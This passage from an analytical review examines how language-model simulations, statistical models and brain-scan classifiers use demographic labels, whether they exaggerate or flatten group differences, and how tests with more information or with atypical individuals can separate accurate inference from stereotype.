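| Simulation with the gap tripled | 3.0 | 2.0 | 36% |
| Simulation with the spread cut to a third | 1.0 | 0.67 | 36% |
| Simulation with the gap halved and the spread cut to a sixth | 0.5 | 0.33 | 36% |

The third simulation makes the groups too similar to each other, yet η² still rises sixfold. The rise in η² from 10 to 65 percent for gender roles could come from gaps between groups that are about four times as wide, or from a spread within groups that is about a quarter as large. Researchers should therefore report the gap and the spread separately.

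Answers in simulated surveys can vary too little. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions as 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area, and registered the predictions before the survey began. The average variance of the simulated answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 among the people who later answered. If the variation between groups had stayed the same, the lower variance would have raised η² by two thirds.

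When a question has a few fixed answers, predicting each group's most common answer for all its members also widens the gap between groups. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another would answer yes, the best single guess is yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second. The gap grows from 20 points to 100, and η² from 4 percent to 100 percent, even though the guesser knows the true shares exactly. The lookup table would also widen the gap on any question where the groups' most common answers differ. Since the single-answer prompt asked the models to predict one specific person's answer, some of the apparent stereotyping may be sensible guessing.

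The distribution prompt should avoid this problem, because a model can answer "60 percent yes" and "40 percent yes". It brought the models' overall distribution of answers much closer to people's, but the index stayed positive. Sonnet's median was 0.104 on the American survey, compared with 0.081 for single answers, and 0.103 on the international one, compared with 0.107. If these figures use the whole of each stated distribution, sensible guessing can't explain them, though the models might still have stated distributions that were too narrow. If they use only the most likely answer from each distribution, sensible guessing could still explain them. Chen and colleagues write that the index captures the full spread within groups, but they give no separate formula for this prompt.

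Chance also raises the index. The human η² comes from the full surveys, but the models' η² comes from only about 100 people per question. Even if a model's answers were unrelated to politics, dividing 100 people into seven political categories would produce an η² of about 6 percent. The median excess on the American survey ranged from 3 to 10 percentage points, so chance may account for much of it. Chance can also widen the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups. But it can't explain why a model produces a figure of 60 to 69 percent when the real figure is 10 percent.

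The American index is also narrow, covering only three questions, on happiness, gender roles and confidence in banks. A related statistic that works for answers with no natural order covered all ten questions and was typically higher in the models than among people. It also rises when a model gives everyone in a group the typical answer, so it doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Which attributes does a model use?

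Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had GPT-4.1-mini answer ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies as 5,441 invented people. For each attribute, they measured the signal available (how much the real groups' answers differed from one another) and the signal recovered (how much closer each simulated group was to its real counterpart than to the other real groups).

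| Attribute | Signal available | Signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 0.132 | 0.085 |
| Party | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Church attendance | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| Political interest | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Race | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Age | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Gender | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Only ideology and party produced a substantial signal. There was almost no gender difference to recover, but there was some difference by race, which the model missed.

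These figures don't show whether the model's gaps were the right size. The available signal is the score a perfect simulation would get, and a model that exaggerates group differences can exceed it, although Chapala and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another answer yes, the available signal is 0.029. A model that has everyone in the first group answer yes and everyone in the second answer no gets a recovered signal of 0.159. If the score is low, the model may have treated the groups alike or given them the wrong differences.

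The design also made race harder to recover. The researchers drew each attribute independently, so their simulated Black respondents had the same mix of parties as everyone else. Real Black Americans are more likely to be Democrats, which contributes to the real racial gap in political answers. The simulated gap could reflect only what the model inferred from race itself.

### Patients with too much income gap and too little racial gap

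The same problem affects Keough's (2026) audit of simulated patients, *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, which found both exaggeration and flattening. Keough had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 fill in mental health questionnaires 28,800 times as patients from 120 demographic groups. For every group with a real average from a large American health survey, the models' depression scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a scale from 0 to 24.

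| Comparison | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low income minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |

Averaged across the four models, the simulated Black–White and Hispanic–White gaps were statistically indistinguishable from zero. But two models put Black patients about 0.2 points above White patients, and the other two put them 0.4 and 0.6 points below.

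Both main errors shrink under a fairer comparison. The low-income descriptions also mentioned Medicaid, the public health insurance for poorer Americans. Real adults with both a low income and Medicaid average 5.52 on the scale, compared with 4.25 for low-income adults in general. Using the Medicaid group as the benchmark widens the real income gap to 3.29, so the models exaggerate it by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.4.

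For race, Keough compared simulated patients with the same income, gender and relationship status, but the real gaps are between whole racial groups, whose incomes differ. If the share of adults with low rather than high incomes were 16 percentage points higher among Black adults than among White adults, income alone would produce a gap of 0.33 points. A model that shows no racial gap between patients of equal income might therefore be right. To find out, the analyst would have to compare real people of equal income, or give the simulated patients each group's real mix of incomes.

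The audit can't show whether the simulated patients within a group were too alike. Each model answered the same description 30 times, so its answers never had to reflect the differences between real people who share a description.

### Why do some studies find exaggeration and others flattening?

The study by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, avoids two of these problems. Its profiles belong to real people, and it uses the probability of every answer, so giving only the typical answer has no advantage. The researchers compared only pairs of groups that differed by at least 5 percentage points in one of their two American surveys.

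The simulated gaps were typically about a fifth the size of the real ones. A logistic regression fitted to real answers recovered 74 percent of the typical gap in one survey and 55 percent in the other. In the first survey, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to reject reducing inequality as a government priority. Seven of the eleven main models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, while the regression put them 17 points apart. So the models understate some racial differences, even when the profiles are realistic.

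This is consistent with the high η² in the other study, since a simulation can narrow the gaps between groups and narrow the spread within them even more. It conflicts with the finding that gaps were two to four times too wide, but the two studies measured different gaps. Chen and colleagues mostly report single answers, which tend to widen gaps, and they include questions on which real groups hardly differ. A model that produced a 10-point gap on every question would more than double a real gap of 4 points and shrink a real gap of 30 points to a third of its size. A study will therefore find more exaggeration if it includes small gaps and more flattening if it selects large ones.

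How well models reproduce group differences also depends on the subject of the question. In the first survey, the typical model Wang and colleagues tested reproduced 76 percent of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 percent of the differences in attitudes. Gaps between income groups were 71 percent of their real size. Religious gaps in attitudes typically vanished, and some reversed. For example, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to hold that the government isn't responsible for people's retirement income, but in seven models atheists were more likely to hold this view. Newer models still have this problem. The researchers also tested GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on this survey, and the best models of any kind reproduced about 60 percent of the real differences, compared with 82 percent for the regression.

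Even a model that uses political labels heavily may not use them well on every subject. In Baltimore, when questions were ranked by how much city and county residents differed, the simulated answers gave nearly the same order as the real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.68 for differences between Black and White residents, but only 0.08 for those between conservatives and liberals. Most of the questions were about local matters such as shops and travel, on which the two political groups barely differed, so there was little real order to find. Even the rankings from two random halves of the actual respondents had a correlation of only 0.35.

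### A push in the same direction for everyone

Adding a demographic profile can also change a model's answers in ways that have little to do with the group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 models rate how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, and compared the ratings with those of real people from the named groups. Twelve of the models had been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, adding a single attribute to their prompts moved their ratings closer to those of White people and men, but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The loss of agreement was largest for Black raters. The eleven models without this training moved closer to every group.

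Occhipinti and colleagues explain this by the direction in which profiles shifted the models' ratings. On politeness, the models' ratings without a profile averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's averaged 0.58. Most profiles raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to people's whether or not the named group gave unusually high ratings. On offensiveness, raising the ratings moved the instruction-tuned models further from people's ratings.

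The paper compares each profile's push with the named group's distance from the average rater, so a push shared by all the profiles counts as an error about the group. Subtracting one group's figure from another's removes the shared push and leaves the gap. For the instruction-tuned models, this gives:

| Rating | Groups compared | Real gap | Gap in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 |
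| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy | Women minus men | +0.029 | +0.014 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 |
| Politeness | Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 |

The same models exaggerated one gap, predicted another that does not exist, halved a third, reversed a fourth, and got the other two about right. The last row changes one of the paper's conclusions. Asian raters found the texts less polite than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' ratings, which Occhipinti and colleagues count as a move in the wrong direction. However, the White profile raised the ratings more, so the gap between the two groups was close to the real one. Some of these gaps are so small that sampling error could account for much of them. Still, they are a good reason to name the groups and the question when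 describing a model as exaggerating or flattening differences.

### Right gap, wrong averages

A model can also get the gap between two groups right while getting both groups' averages wrong. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared simulated and real answers to three questions about loneliness in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. In all four countries, people aged 18 to 34 scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than people aged 65 or over, on a total score that runs from 3 to 9.

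DeepSeek V4 Flash was the only one of three models to rate younger people as lonelier than older people in every country. In France, its averages were 4.34 for the young and 3.40 for the old, against real figures of 5.05 and 4.06. It underestimated both groups by about 0.7 points, so the gap between them was almost exactly right. Mistral Small 4 reversed the gap in three countries and GPT-5.6 Terra in two, mainly because they overestimated older people's loneliness. This fits the stereotype of the lonely pensioner, though Li and colleagues note that their design can't establish the cause.

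The direction of the age gap in loneliness depended on how the model was asked. When GPT-5.6 Terra answered as individual Italians, older ones came out 0.65 points lonelier than younger ones. When it estimated the distribution of scores in each age group, older Italians came out 0.85 points less lonely, close to the real difference of 0.89. So a reversed gap in simulated answers doesn't prove that the model lacks the right information about the groups. However, the survey dates from 2022, and its results may have been in the model's training text.

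The human figure also depends on the sample. In a second sample, recruited from online consumer panels, the French age gap was 0.52 points instead of 1.00. With 0.52 as the benchmark, a different French estimate is the best match.

A model could match a good survey perfectly without distinguishing the possible causes of the gap. Younger adults might be lonelier because of their age, their generation or how many of them live alone. The survey answers may also be biased, like the tutors' ratings in world B, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the questions work in the same way at different ages. If older French people were as lonely as younger ones but scored a point lower because they were less willing to admit it, a model that reproduced the one-point gap would predict their answers correctly but underestimate their loneliness.

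## Does the effect shrink as information about the person grows?

A longer questionnaire should reduce the weight on age in world A, where age makes up for noisy scores, but it can't in world B, where the weight comes from the tutors' ratings. The college can therefore test which world it is in by adding to its ten questions and checking whether the weight falls.

### What a longer questionnaire should do

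Suppose the new questions are of the same kind and quality as the old ones. With n times as many questions,

new reliability = nρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Doubling the questionnaire's length raises its reliability from 0.70 to 0.82, and quadrupling it raises reliability to 0.90. If the college refits its model each time, the earlier formula, (1 − ρ)d − ρe, gives the best weight on age in worlds A and C. Here ρ is the questionnaire's reliability, d is the real gap in persistence, and e is the questionnaire's error for older learners.

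| World | 10 questions | 20 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: real difference, noisy questionnaire | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| B: tutors overrate older learners | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C: new questions share the old ones' fault | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| C: new questions are fair | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| D: fixed bonus for older learners | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D: false belief that older learners are more persistent | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

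The weight rises in world C because the model relies more on the score as the score becomes more reliable, and so must correct more of the questionnaire's error. With a perfectly reliable but equally unfair questionnaire, the weight would reach 0.21. The rise occurs only if the new questions are as unfair as the old ones. If the 30 extra questions are fair, they dilute the error from 0.21 to about 0.05, and the weight follows exactly the same curve as in world A. The college would then probably conclude that older learners really are more persistent, even though it had only made its questionnaire fairer.

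The two rows for world D describe a model that nobody refits, since refitting would remove the error. A language model, for example, can read 40 answers instead of ten without being refitted. If it adds 0.15 for older learners, the effect stays the same. If it instead wrongly assumes that older learners are half a standard deviation more persistent, and combines that assumption with the score according to Kelley's formula, the effect shrinks just as in world A. A falling curve is therefore good evidence that the model is using age to fill in for missing information about the trait, but no evidence that its assumption about older learners is true.

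A flat curve is also ambiguous, because it could result from biased ratings or from a trait, such as planning, that none of the new questions measure.

If half of the learners are older, the college would need about 650 people to answer all 40 questions to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the fall in world A from no change.

The test also has to track the weight on age, which compares learners with the same score, rather than the gap between the two groups' average predictions. In world A, that gap is 0.50 at every questionnaire length if the model has age as an input. Without age, it grows from 0.36 with ten questions to 0.42 with 20 and 0.45 with 40, because a longer questionnaire picks up more of the real difference. So if a gap between groups widens as information improves, the likely reason is that the model was not using the label.

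### Employers who learn about their workers

Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, applied this reasoning to wages. An employer knows little about a school leaver but learns more by watching them work, so years of experience take the place of extra questions. They used data on 2,976 Black and White American men, whom a national survey had followed from youth until 1992. The survey recorded the men's scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a skills test whose results employers could not normally see.

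If employers use education as a stand-in for skills they can't see, pay should depend heavily on education at first. Later it should depend more on the skills themselves, and so more on the test score and less on education. The drop in education's effect shows up only if the analyst lets the effect of the test score vary with experience. Otherwise, the estimated effect of education still includes the effect of skills that go with it, for the same reason that the average gap in world A stays at 0.50.

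The wages followed this pattern. Among men new to work, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the test earned almost no more than the others, but after ten years they earned about 7 percent more. Over the same period, the extra pay for each year of education fell from about 8.6 percent to 6.1 percent. The rise for the test score was clear, but the fall for education was just short of significance at the 5 percent level.

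The theory also predicts that the effect of education should fall by the increase in the effect of the hidden measures, multiplied by how strongly education predicts those measures. Altonji and Pierret checked this using the test score, the father's education and a sibling's wage together. For White men, the predicted fall in the effect of a year's education was 0.21 percentage points per year of experience, and the actual fall was 0.20. For Black men, the figures were 0.42 and 0.49.

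Job training could explain part of the result, since able workers may get more training and so earn more later. But educated workers usually get more training too, which should make education matter more for wages over time. Altonji and Pierret still found that it mattered less over time after they added the survey's patchy training records, though they could not say how much of the overall pattern came from training and how much from employers learning about their workers.

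The results for race were different. Among men with the same education, test score and type of first job, pay barely differed by race at the start of their careers. Ten years later, Black men earned about 12 percent less. If employers had made full use of race to predict productivity, most of the gap should have been there from the start. Altonji and Pierret concluded that employers made little or no use of race as information in setting wages.

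That conclusion is much less secure than the one about education. The estimate for new workers was so imprecise that a starting gap of 12 percent in either direction would also fit the data. A widening gap could also come from discrimination that gets worse in senior jobs, or from Black men having less access to mentors and training. Altonji and Pierret raise both possibilities. They also did not study who got hired.

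### Prejudice or a mistaken belief?

Altonji and Pierret used "statistical discrimination" only for beliefs that are right on average. Economists have rarely checked whether people's beliefs about groups meet that condition. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Almost all of the papers found discrimination, and 49 tried to establish whether it came from prejudice or from beliefs about the groups. Only seven of the 105 tested whether those beliefs were accurate. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues call unequal treatment that comes from false beliefs *inaccurate statistical discrimination*.

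Their model shows why this is a problem. Suppose an admissions officer at the college sees each applicant's questionnaire score, estimates the applicant's persistence, and admits anyone whose estimate clears a bar. In the notation used here, the lowest score that gets an applicant in is

cut-off score = (bar − (1 − ρ) × believed group average) ÷ ρ.

One officer believes that older and younger applicants are equally persistent but dislikes teaching the young, and sets the bar 0.15 higher for them. Another sets the same bar for everyone but believes that older applicants are 0.5 more persistent. A third sets the bar 0.06 higher for younger applicants and believes that older applicants are 0.3 more persistent. With ten questions, all three require younger applicants to score 0.21 higher. They could make the same decision about every applicant, so an experiment that swaps the ages on application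 forms can't distinguish them. Bohren and colleagues call the full set of these combinations of bars and beliefs an *isodiscrimination curve*.

Many researchers try to solve this with an *outcome test*, which compares decisions with what later happened, such as whether a gap in loan approvals matches the gap in defaults. If older and younger learners are equally persistent, researchers usually conclude that the officers are prejudiced. That conclusion would be wrong for an officer who holds a false belief but has no prejudice.

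Outcome data therefore identify the source of discrimination only if the decision-maker's beliefs are accurate. Without that assumption, the data can sometimes rule out that the decision-maker has accurate beliefs and no prejudice, but they can't establish it. An officer who overestimates older applicants' persistence but is prejudiced in favour of younger ones could make the same decisions as an unprejudiced officer with accurate beliefs.

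One of the three remedies Bohren and colleagues examine is to vary how much information the evaluator gets. With 40 questions, the officer who dislikes the young would still require them to score 0.17 higher, and even with a perfect questionnaire the difference would be 0.15. For the officer with the false belief, the difference would be 0.05 with 40 questions and zero with a perfect questionnaire. Because both differences shrink, the analyst has to estimate what each would be with a perfect questionnaire. Bohren and colleagues prove that, in their model, decisions at two levels of information are enough to calculate the officer's bar for each group, but not to recover the officer's beliefs. The analyst therefore can't tell whether an officer thinks younger applicants are less persistent or thinks the questionnaire works less well for them.

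The extra information must be of the same kind as the original, such as five customer reviews instead of one. If the college supplements the questionnaire with a teacher's reference instead of more questions, the officer may think references are more informative about younger applicants, who left school recently. The officer's treatment of the two groups would then change for a reason unrelated to the amount of information, and the calculation would fail.

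The other remedies are to ask evaluators what they believe about each group, and to give them accurate information about it and see whether their decisions change. The information should change the decisions of people who were merely mistaken, but probably not of those whose beliefs are an excuse for hostility.

### A hiring experiment with known beliefs

To test these last two remedies, Bohren and colleagues paid 589 people in the United States and India to answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles that listed a worker's age, gender and country, along with trivia such as a favourite film, but not their maths score. For each profile, the employer named the most they would pay to hire the worker, and earned one cent per correct answer if the hire went through. A one-cent gap in wages is therefore comparable to a gap of one correct answer.

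| Comparison | Gap in wages offered | Gap in real scores | Gap employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| American minus Indian workers | −2.14 | +0.65 | −2.72 |
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |
| Younger minus older workers | +0.54 | +0.37 | +1.84 |

(Wages are in cents and scores in correct answers. The real gaps by country and age, and the wage gap by age, are not statistically significant.)

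An outcome test, which compares the first two columns, would indicate prejudice against Americans, because they scored at least as well as Indians but got lower offers. But employers said they expected Americans to get 2.72 fewer answers right than Indians, which is more than enough to account for the lower offers. For gender, the outcome test would indicate prejudice against men, because their advantage in pay was 2.27 smaller than their advantage in scores. It was only 0.84 smaller than the advantage in scores that employers said they expected.

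Even 0.84 may not reflect a preference. In all three comparisons, the wage gap was smaller than the performance gap that employers expected. Cautious employers would produce this pattern if they raised their offers by less than a cent for each extra answer they expected. The researchers asked about beliefs after the offers were made, so employers might also have made up beliefs to justify their offers. To check this, the researchers paid half of the employers for accuracy, and those employers reported nearly the same beliefs as the rest.

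The researchers then told employers the true average for each group and had them make offers to ten more workers. The advantage of Indian workers fell by between half and four fifths, depending on the statistical model, which suggests that most of it had come from mistaken beliefs about those averages. But correcting false beliefs can also increase discrimination. Women had been offered 1.05 cents less than men, and the gap grew by a further 0.6 to 1.0 cents after the correction, because employers had underestimated how far apart men's and women's scores were.

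In this experiment, the researchers did not ask employers about their beliefs again after giving them the correct averages, so they can't tell whether the employers who kept favouring Indian workers rejected the information or had another motive. Some employers may also have changed their offers because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to.

### Which remedies work on a trained model?

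Varying the amount of information carries over best. The college refits a conventional statistical model at each length and compares the weights. It can put 10, 20 or 40 of a learner's answers in a language model's prompt and run a counterfactual swap each time.

But a label may lose influence in a long prompt just because there is more text around it. To check, the college can add 30 answers about something unrelated to persistence, such as favourite foods. If the effect of age falls as far as it did with 30 relevant answers, little of the fall came from learning about the person.

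The college should also compare the language model's curve with the best weights from a regression fitted to data from real learners at each length. A shrinking effect can make predictions worse. In world C, when the new questions have the same fault as the old ones, a language model that gradually stopped using age would increasingly underrate older learners.

In yes-or-no predictions, the effect of a demographic label can grow before it shrinks as information about the person increases, even if the model uses its assumption about the group consistently. Suppose a model assumes that 10 percent of younger learners and 1 percent of older ones could pass a very hard course. It then receives evidence about one learner that is ten times as common among people who could pass as among people who couldn't. The probability rises to 53 percent if the learner is labelled younger and 9 percent if older,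 so the gap grows from 9 points to 44. If the evidence is instead 1,000 times as common among those who could pass, the probabilities are 99 and 91 percent, and the gap is 8 points. In related work on wages, Escudé and colleagues conclude that more information weakens false beliefs about a group, but is certain to narrow pay gaps between equally skilled groups only under strict conditions, and can widen them.

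Supplying correct information carries over to models in part. The college can refit a fitted model on accurate records, or state the true group averages in a language model's prompt. If the predictions move towards the correct ones, a false assumption probably caused at least part of the error. If they don't move, a language model may just be making poor use of the statistics in its prompt. A person's refusal to adjust hints at hostility, but there is no reason to infer a motive from a model's failure to adjust.

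Asking for beliefs works properly only with a human evaluator, because a regression has no beliefs to report. A language model will estimate any group's average on request, but that estimate is another output and may be only weakly related to how the model predicts individuals. In the loneliness study described earlier, one model's group estimates and individual predictions conflicted on whether older or younger Italians were lonelier.

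The college's tutors, though, are human evaluators. In world B, it could ask them how persistent they think older and younger learners are, tell them the truth, and compare their later ratings. It could also collect ratings in the second, sixth and twelfth weeks. If tutors overrate older learners because of a false belief, the bias should shrink as they see more of each person's work, but there is no reason for it to shrink if they mark older learners up because they enjoy teaching them.

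### Language models given vaguer or fuller descriptions

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) varied how much information language models had about the students they advised. When the descriptions were vague, the models' answers for students from different demographic groups differed from those for a control student by an average of 0.19, ignoring direction. When the descriptions included concrete metrics, the average difference fell to 0.07. It fell from 0.31 to 0.08 for socioeconomic groups and from 0.15 to 0.06 for racial groups.

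The study suggests that the models fill gaps in the information with demographic associations. The results support that, but the associations could be true or false, since in either case the effect would shrink as information grows. The metrics also differed in kind from the vague descriptions, so the study did not vary only the amount of information.

On one question, the effect reversed. With vague but positive descriptions, the models rated immigrant and working-class students as more to blame for lack of effort than the control student, by 0.25 and 0.23. With neutral metrics, they rated these students more sympathetically than the control, by 0.30 and 0.29. If the models had only relied less on a fixed assumption about effort, the difference would have shrunk towards zero without reversing. It reversed perhaps because the two descriptions implied different levels of achievement. A middling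 record may count as a success for a student with fewer advantages, while vague praise gives the models no record to assess.

### Looking for the estimate inside the model

A language model's stated beliefs are unreliable, so some researchers look for its estimate of a person in its internal calculations. Fuentes and Mueller did this in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) with three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They used 100 work-related questions from each of 20 professions and added a sentence about the user. Some prompts gave only a demographic fact ("For reference, I'm a woman"), and others also gave an occupation.

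As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called *activations*. Fuentes and Mueller collected activations for sentences by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for sentences by beginners. They then calculated

expertise direction = average activations for experts − average activations for beginners.

A prompt's *expertise score* is how far its activations lie along this direction. To test whether the direction affects what a model writes, they used *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running:

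new activations = old activations + α × expertise direction.

The models' answers used longer sentences and harder words when α was positive, and became simpler when it was negative. In a separate test, the models judged 111 résumés for an IT job, and steering changed their decisions too. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring in 50 percent of cases without steering, 75 percent with a positive α and 25 percent with a negative α.

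The scores mostly behaved as a measure of expertise should. They were higher for adults than for children, and when the user's occupation matched the question. But they also varied with demographic facts alone. In Gemma-2-2B, scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while in Gemma-2-9B they were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The difficulty of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of a model's outputs can miss its internal biases.

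Stating a relevant occupation usually brought the groups' expertise scores closer together in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, as expected if the models had been using demographics in place of missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, it often pushed the scores further apart, which no simple account of missing information would predict. This model's scores may therefore reflect something besides expertise.

The main weakness is in the prompts that give no occupation. Fuentes and Mueller treat race, gender and income as irrelevant to expertise among people with the same profession and education, and they count any effect of these facts as bias. But a prompt with only "I'm a woman" doesn't hold profession constant. If a question is about merging code, the model may be inferring how likely the user is to be a developer, and most developers are men. The inference might be accurate, exaggerated or false,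 and the experiment includes no real users to check it against. Adding the occupation is therefore more like measuring a missing trait than adding questions to a questionnaire.

The evidence for hidden racial and gender bias is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The text describes differences by race, but the caption of the main chart reports no significant differences between racial or gender groups. For the hiring test, an appendix likewise reports no significant differences in hiring rates or expertise scores. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates even tended to have slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction can't be the main factor in that model's decisions. Deliberately steering the model changes its output, but the natural difference between two groups may be too small to have any effect.

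A better experiment would pair each demographic fact with both relevant and irrelevant occupations. Fuentes and Mueller tested irrelevant occupations only in prompts without demographics. If "I'm a woman, and I'm a chef" narrowed the gap in scores on a coding question as much as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer", the extra words alone could explain the change. If only the relevant occupation narrowed it, the models had probably been inferring the user's job from the demographic fact.

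## Does the model fail people who do not fit their group's profile?

In world A, a very persistent 22-year-old and a 50-year-old who gives up easily are both unusual for their age group. A model that measures persistence itself should be about as accurate for them as for anyone else, but one that has mostly learned what younger and older learners are like should underrate the 22-year-old and overrate the 50-year-old. So the college can learn from which people the model gets wrong, as well as from how often it is wrong. This *atypical-member test* also works on models that never receive a group label, since a voice or a brain scan can reveal the group.

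### Brain scans and 16 cognitive tests

Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, tried to predict from brain activity whether people would score high or low on cognitive tests. They scanned 129 people at Yale, twice at rest and six times during tasks. They divided the brain into 268 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair rose and fell together (*functional connectivity*). The participants also took tests that gave 16 scores, on abilities such as vocabulary and solving pattern puzzles. A score counted as high or low if it was at least a third of a standard deviation above or below the test's published average.

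The researchers left out each person in turn and trained a model on the others to classify that person as a high or low scorer. The model selected the connections that correlated with the test score, added up their strengths, and used the totals to separate the two groups. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times with different training samples. With the best scan for each test, the models beat chance on 14 of the 16 scores and were right 68 percent of the time on average.

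In nearly every repetition, the models classified most people correctly and the same smaller group wrongly. This is weak evidence of systematic error, because the training samples overlapped heavily, and near-identical models make the same mistakes. But the models also tended to misclassify the same people whichever scan they used, and tests of similar abilities produced similar sets of misclassified people.

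### Models that work backwards

Greene and colleagues next trained separate models on the people they had classified correctly and the people they had misclassified. They tested each model on two other datasets, first with 163 people scanned at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and later with 664 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study.

| Model trained on | Accuracy for correctly classified people in the other dataset | Accuracy for misclassified people in the other dataset |
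|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Above chance | Below chance |
| Correctly classified people | Above chance | Below chance |
| Misclassified people | Below chance | Above chance |

When Greene and colleagues swapped the connections associated with high and low scores, a model trained on one kind of person worked for the other. It was right 64 percent of the time between the Yale and UCLA samples, and 76 percent between the Yale and Human Connectome Project samples. The researchers infer that mostly the same connections matter in both kinds of people, but in opposite directions.

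The way they formed the two groups makes this result almost inevitable. A misclassified person is, by definition, someone whose brain data suggest a high score but who scored low on the test, or the reverse. A model trained only on such people has to learn the relationship backwards, even if they were all misclassified because they slept badly before the test. If the original models generalise from one dataset to another, the models trained on misclassified people will too.

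*Predicting cognitive functioning in early psychosis* (O'Neill, Pax and colleagues, 2025) found the same reversal in 92 patients. A model trained on correctly classified patients made predictions that correlated at −0.62 with the other patients' scores on reasoning and other fluid abilities. Reversing the sign of the predictions necessarily changed the correlation to +0.62.

### Who are the misclassified people?

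Greene and colleagues found that five of the 15 covariates they checked predicted misclassification among both high and low scorers: age, race, education, overall cognitive ability and head movement in the scanner.

| Characteristic | Correlation with misclassification, low scorers | Correlation with misclassification, high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| More education | +0.32 | −0.33 |
| Older | −0.38 | +0.32 |
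| More head movement | −0.40 | +0.48 |

The models tended to misclassify low scorers with a lot of education and high scorers with little. They also tended to mistake White low scorers for high scorers, and high scorers from other racial groups for low scorers, even though the models had no information about race.

The other two datasets showed similar trends, but the profile depended on who was in the sample. At UCLA, where many participants had a psychiatric diagnosis, symptoms and medication also predicted misclassification. In the Human Connectome Project, which recruited healthy people, symptoms had no clear link with test scores.

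The evidence from early psychosis is weaker. The models more often misclassified low scorers whose parents had a high socioeconomic status, and high scorers who had taken antipsychotic drugs for longer. But O'Neill and colleagues tested eight characteristics separately in low and high scorers, and about one of those 16 tests should look significant by chance.

### How large should these errors be?

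Even the best possible prediction fails atypical people more than typical ones. In world A, the college's model weights age exactly as Kelley's formula recommends, with these results:

| Learner | True persistence | Average prediction | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, persistent | 1.5 | 1.05 | −0.45 |
| Older, persistent | 1.5 | 1.20 | −0.30 |
| Younger, not persistent | −1.0 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
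| Older, not persistent | −1.0 | −0.55 | +0.45 |

The errors are half as large again for the two learners who defy their group's profile. The college therefore has to compare the extra error with the amount a well-founded model would make. Call the extra error the amount by which the model underrates a younger learner compared with an older one who has the same recorded outcome. If the model uses group membership as well as it can,

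expected extra error = (1 − R²) × gap between the groups' average outcomes,

where R² is the share of the variance in the outcome, within each group, that the model explains. In world A, the tutors' ratings are accurate and R² equals the questionnaire's reliability, so the expected figure is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the ratings were noisy, R² would be lower and the expected extra error larger.

| World | Gap in tutors' ratings | Expected extra error | Model's extra error |
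|---|---|---|---|
| A: real difference, noisy questionnaire | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B: tutors overrate older learners | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| C: questionnaire underrates older learners | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: false assumption in the model | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Only world D fails the test. World B passes because the ratings share the model's bias.

The formula also shows why brain-based models would fail atypical people so badly even if they contained no false assumptions. O'Neill and colleagues' predictions of overall cognition correlated 0.30 with patients' scores, an R² of about 0.09. If scans reveal which group a person belongs to, a model this weak should make an extra error for atypical people equal to about 91 percent of the gap between the groups. An extra error larger than the gap would be much better evidence of a stereotype than a list of misclassified people.

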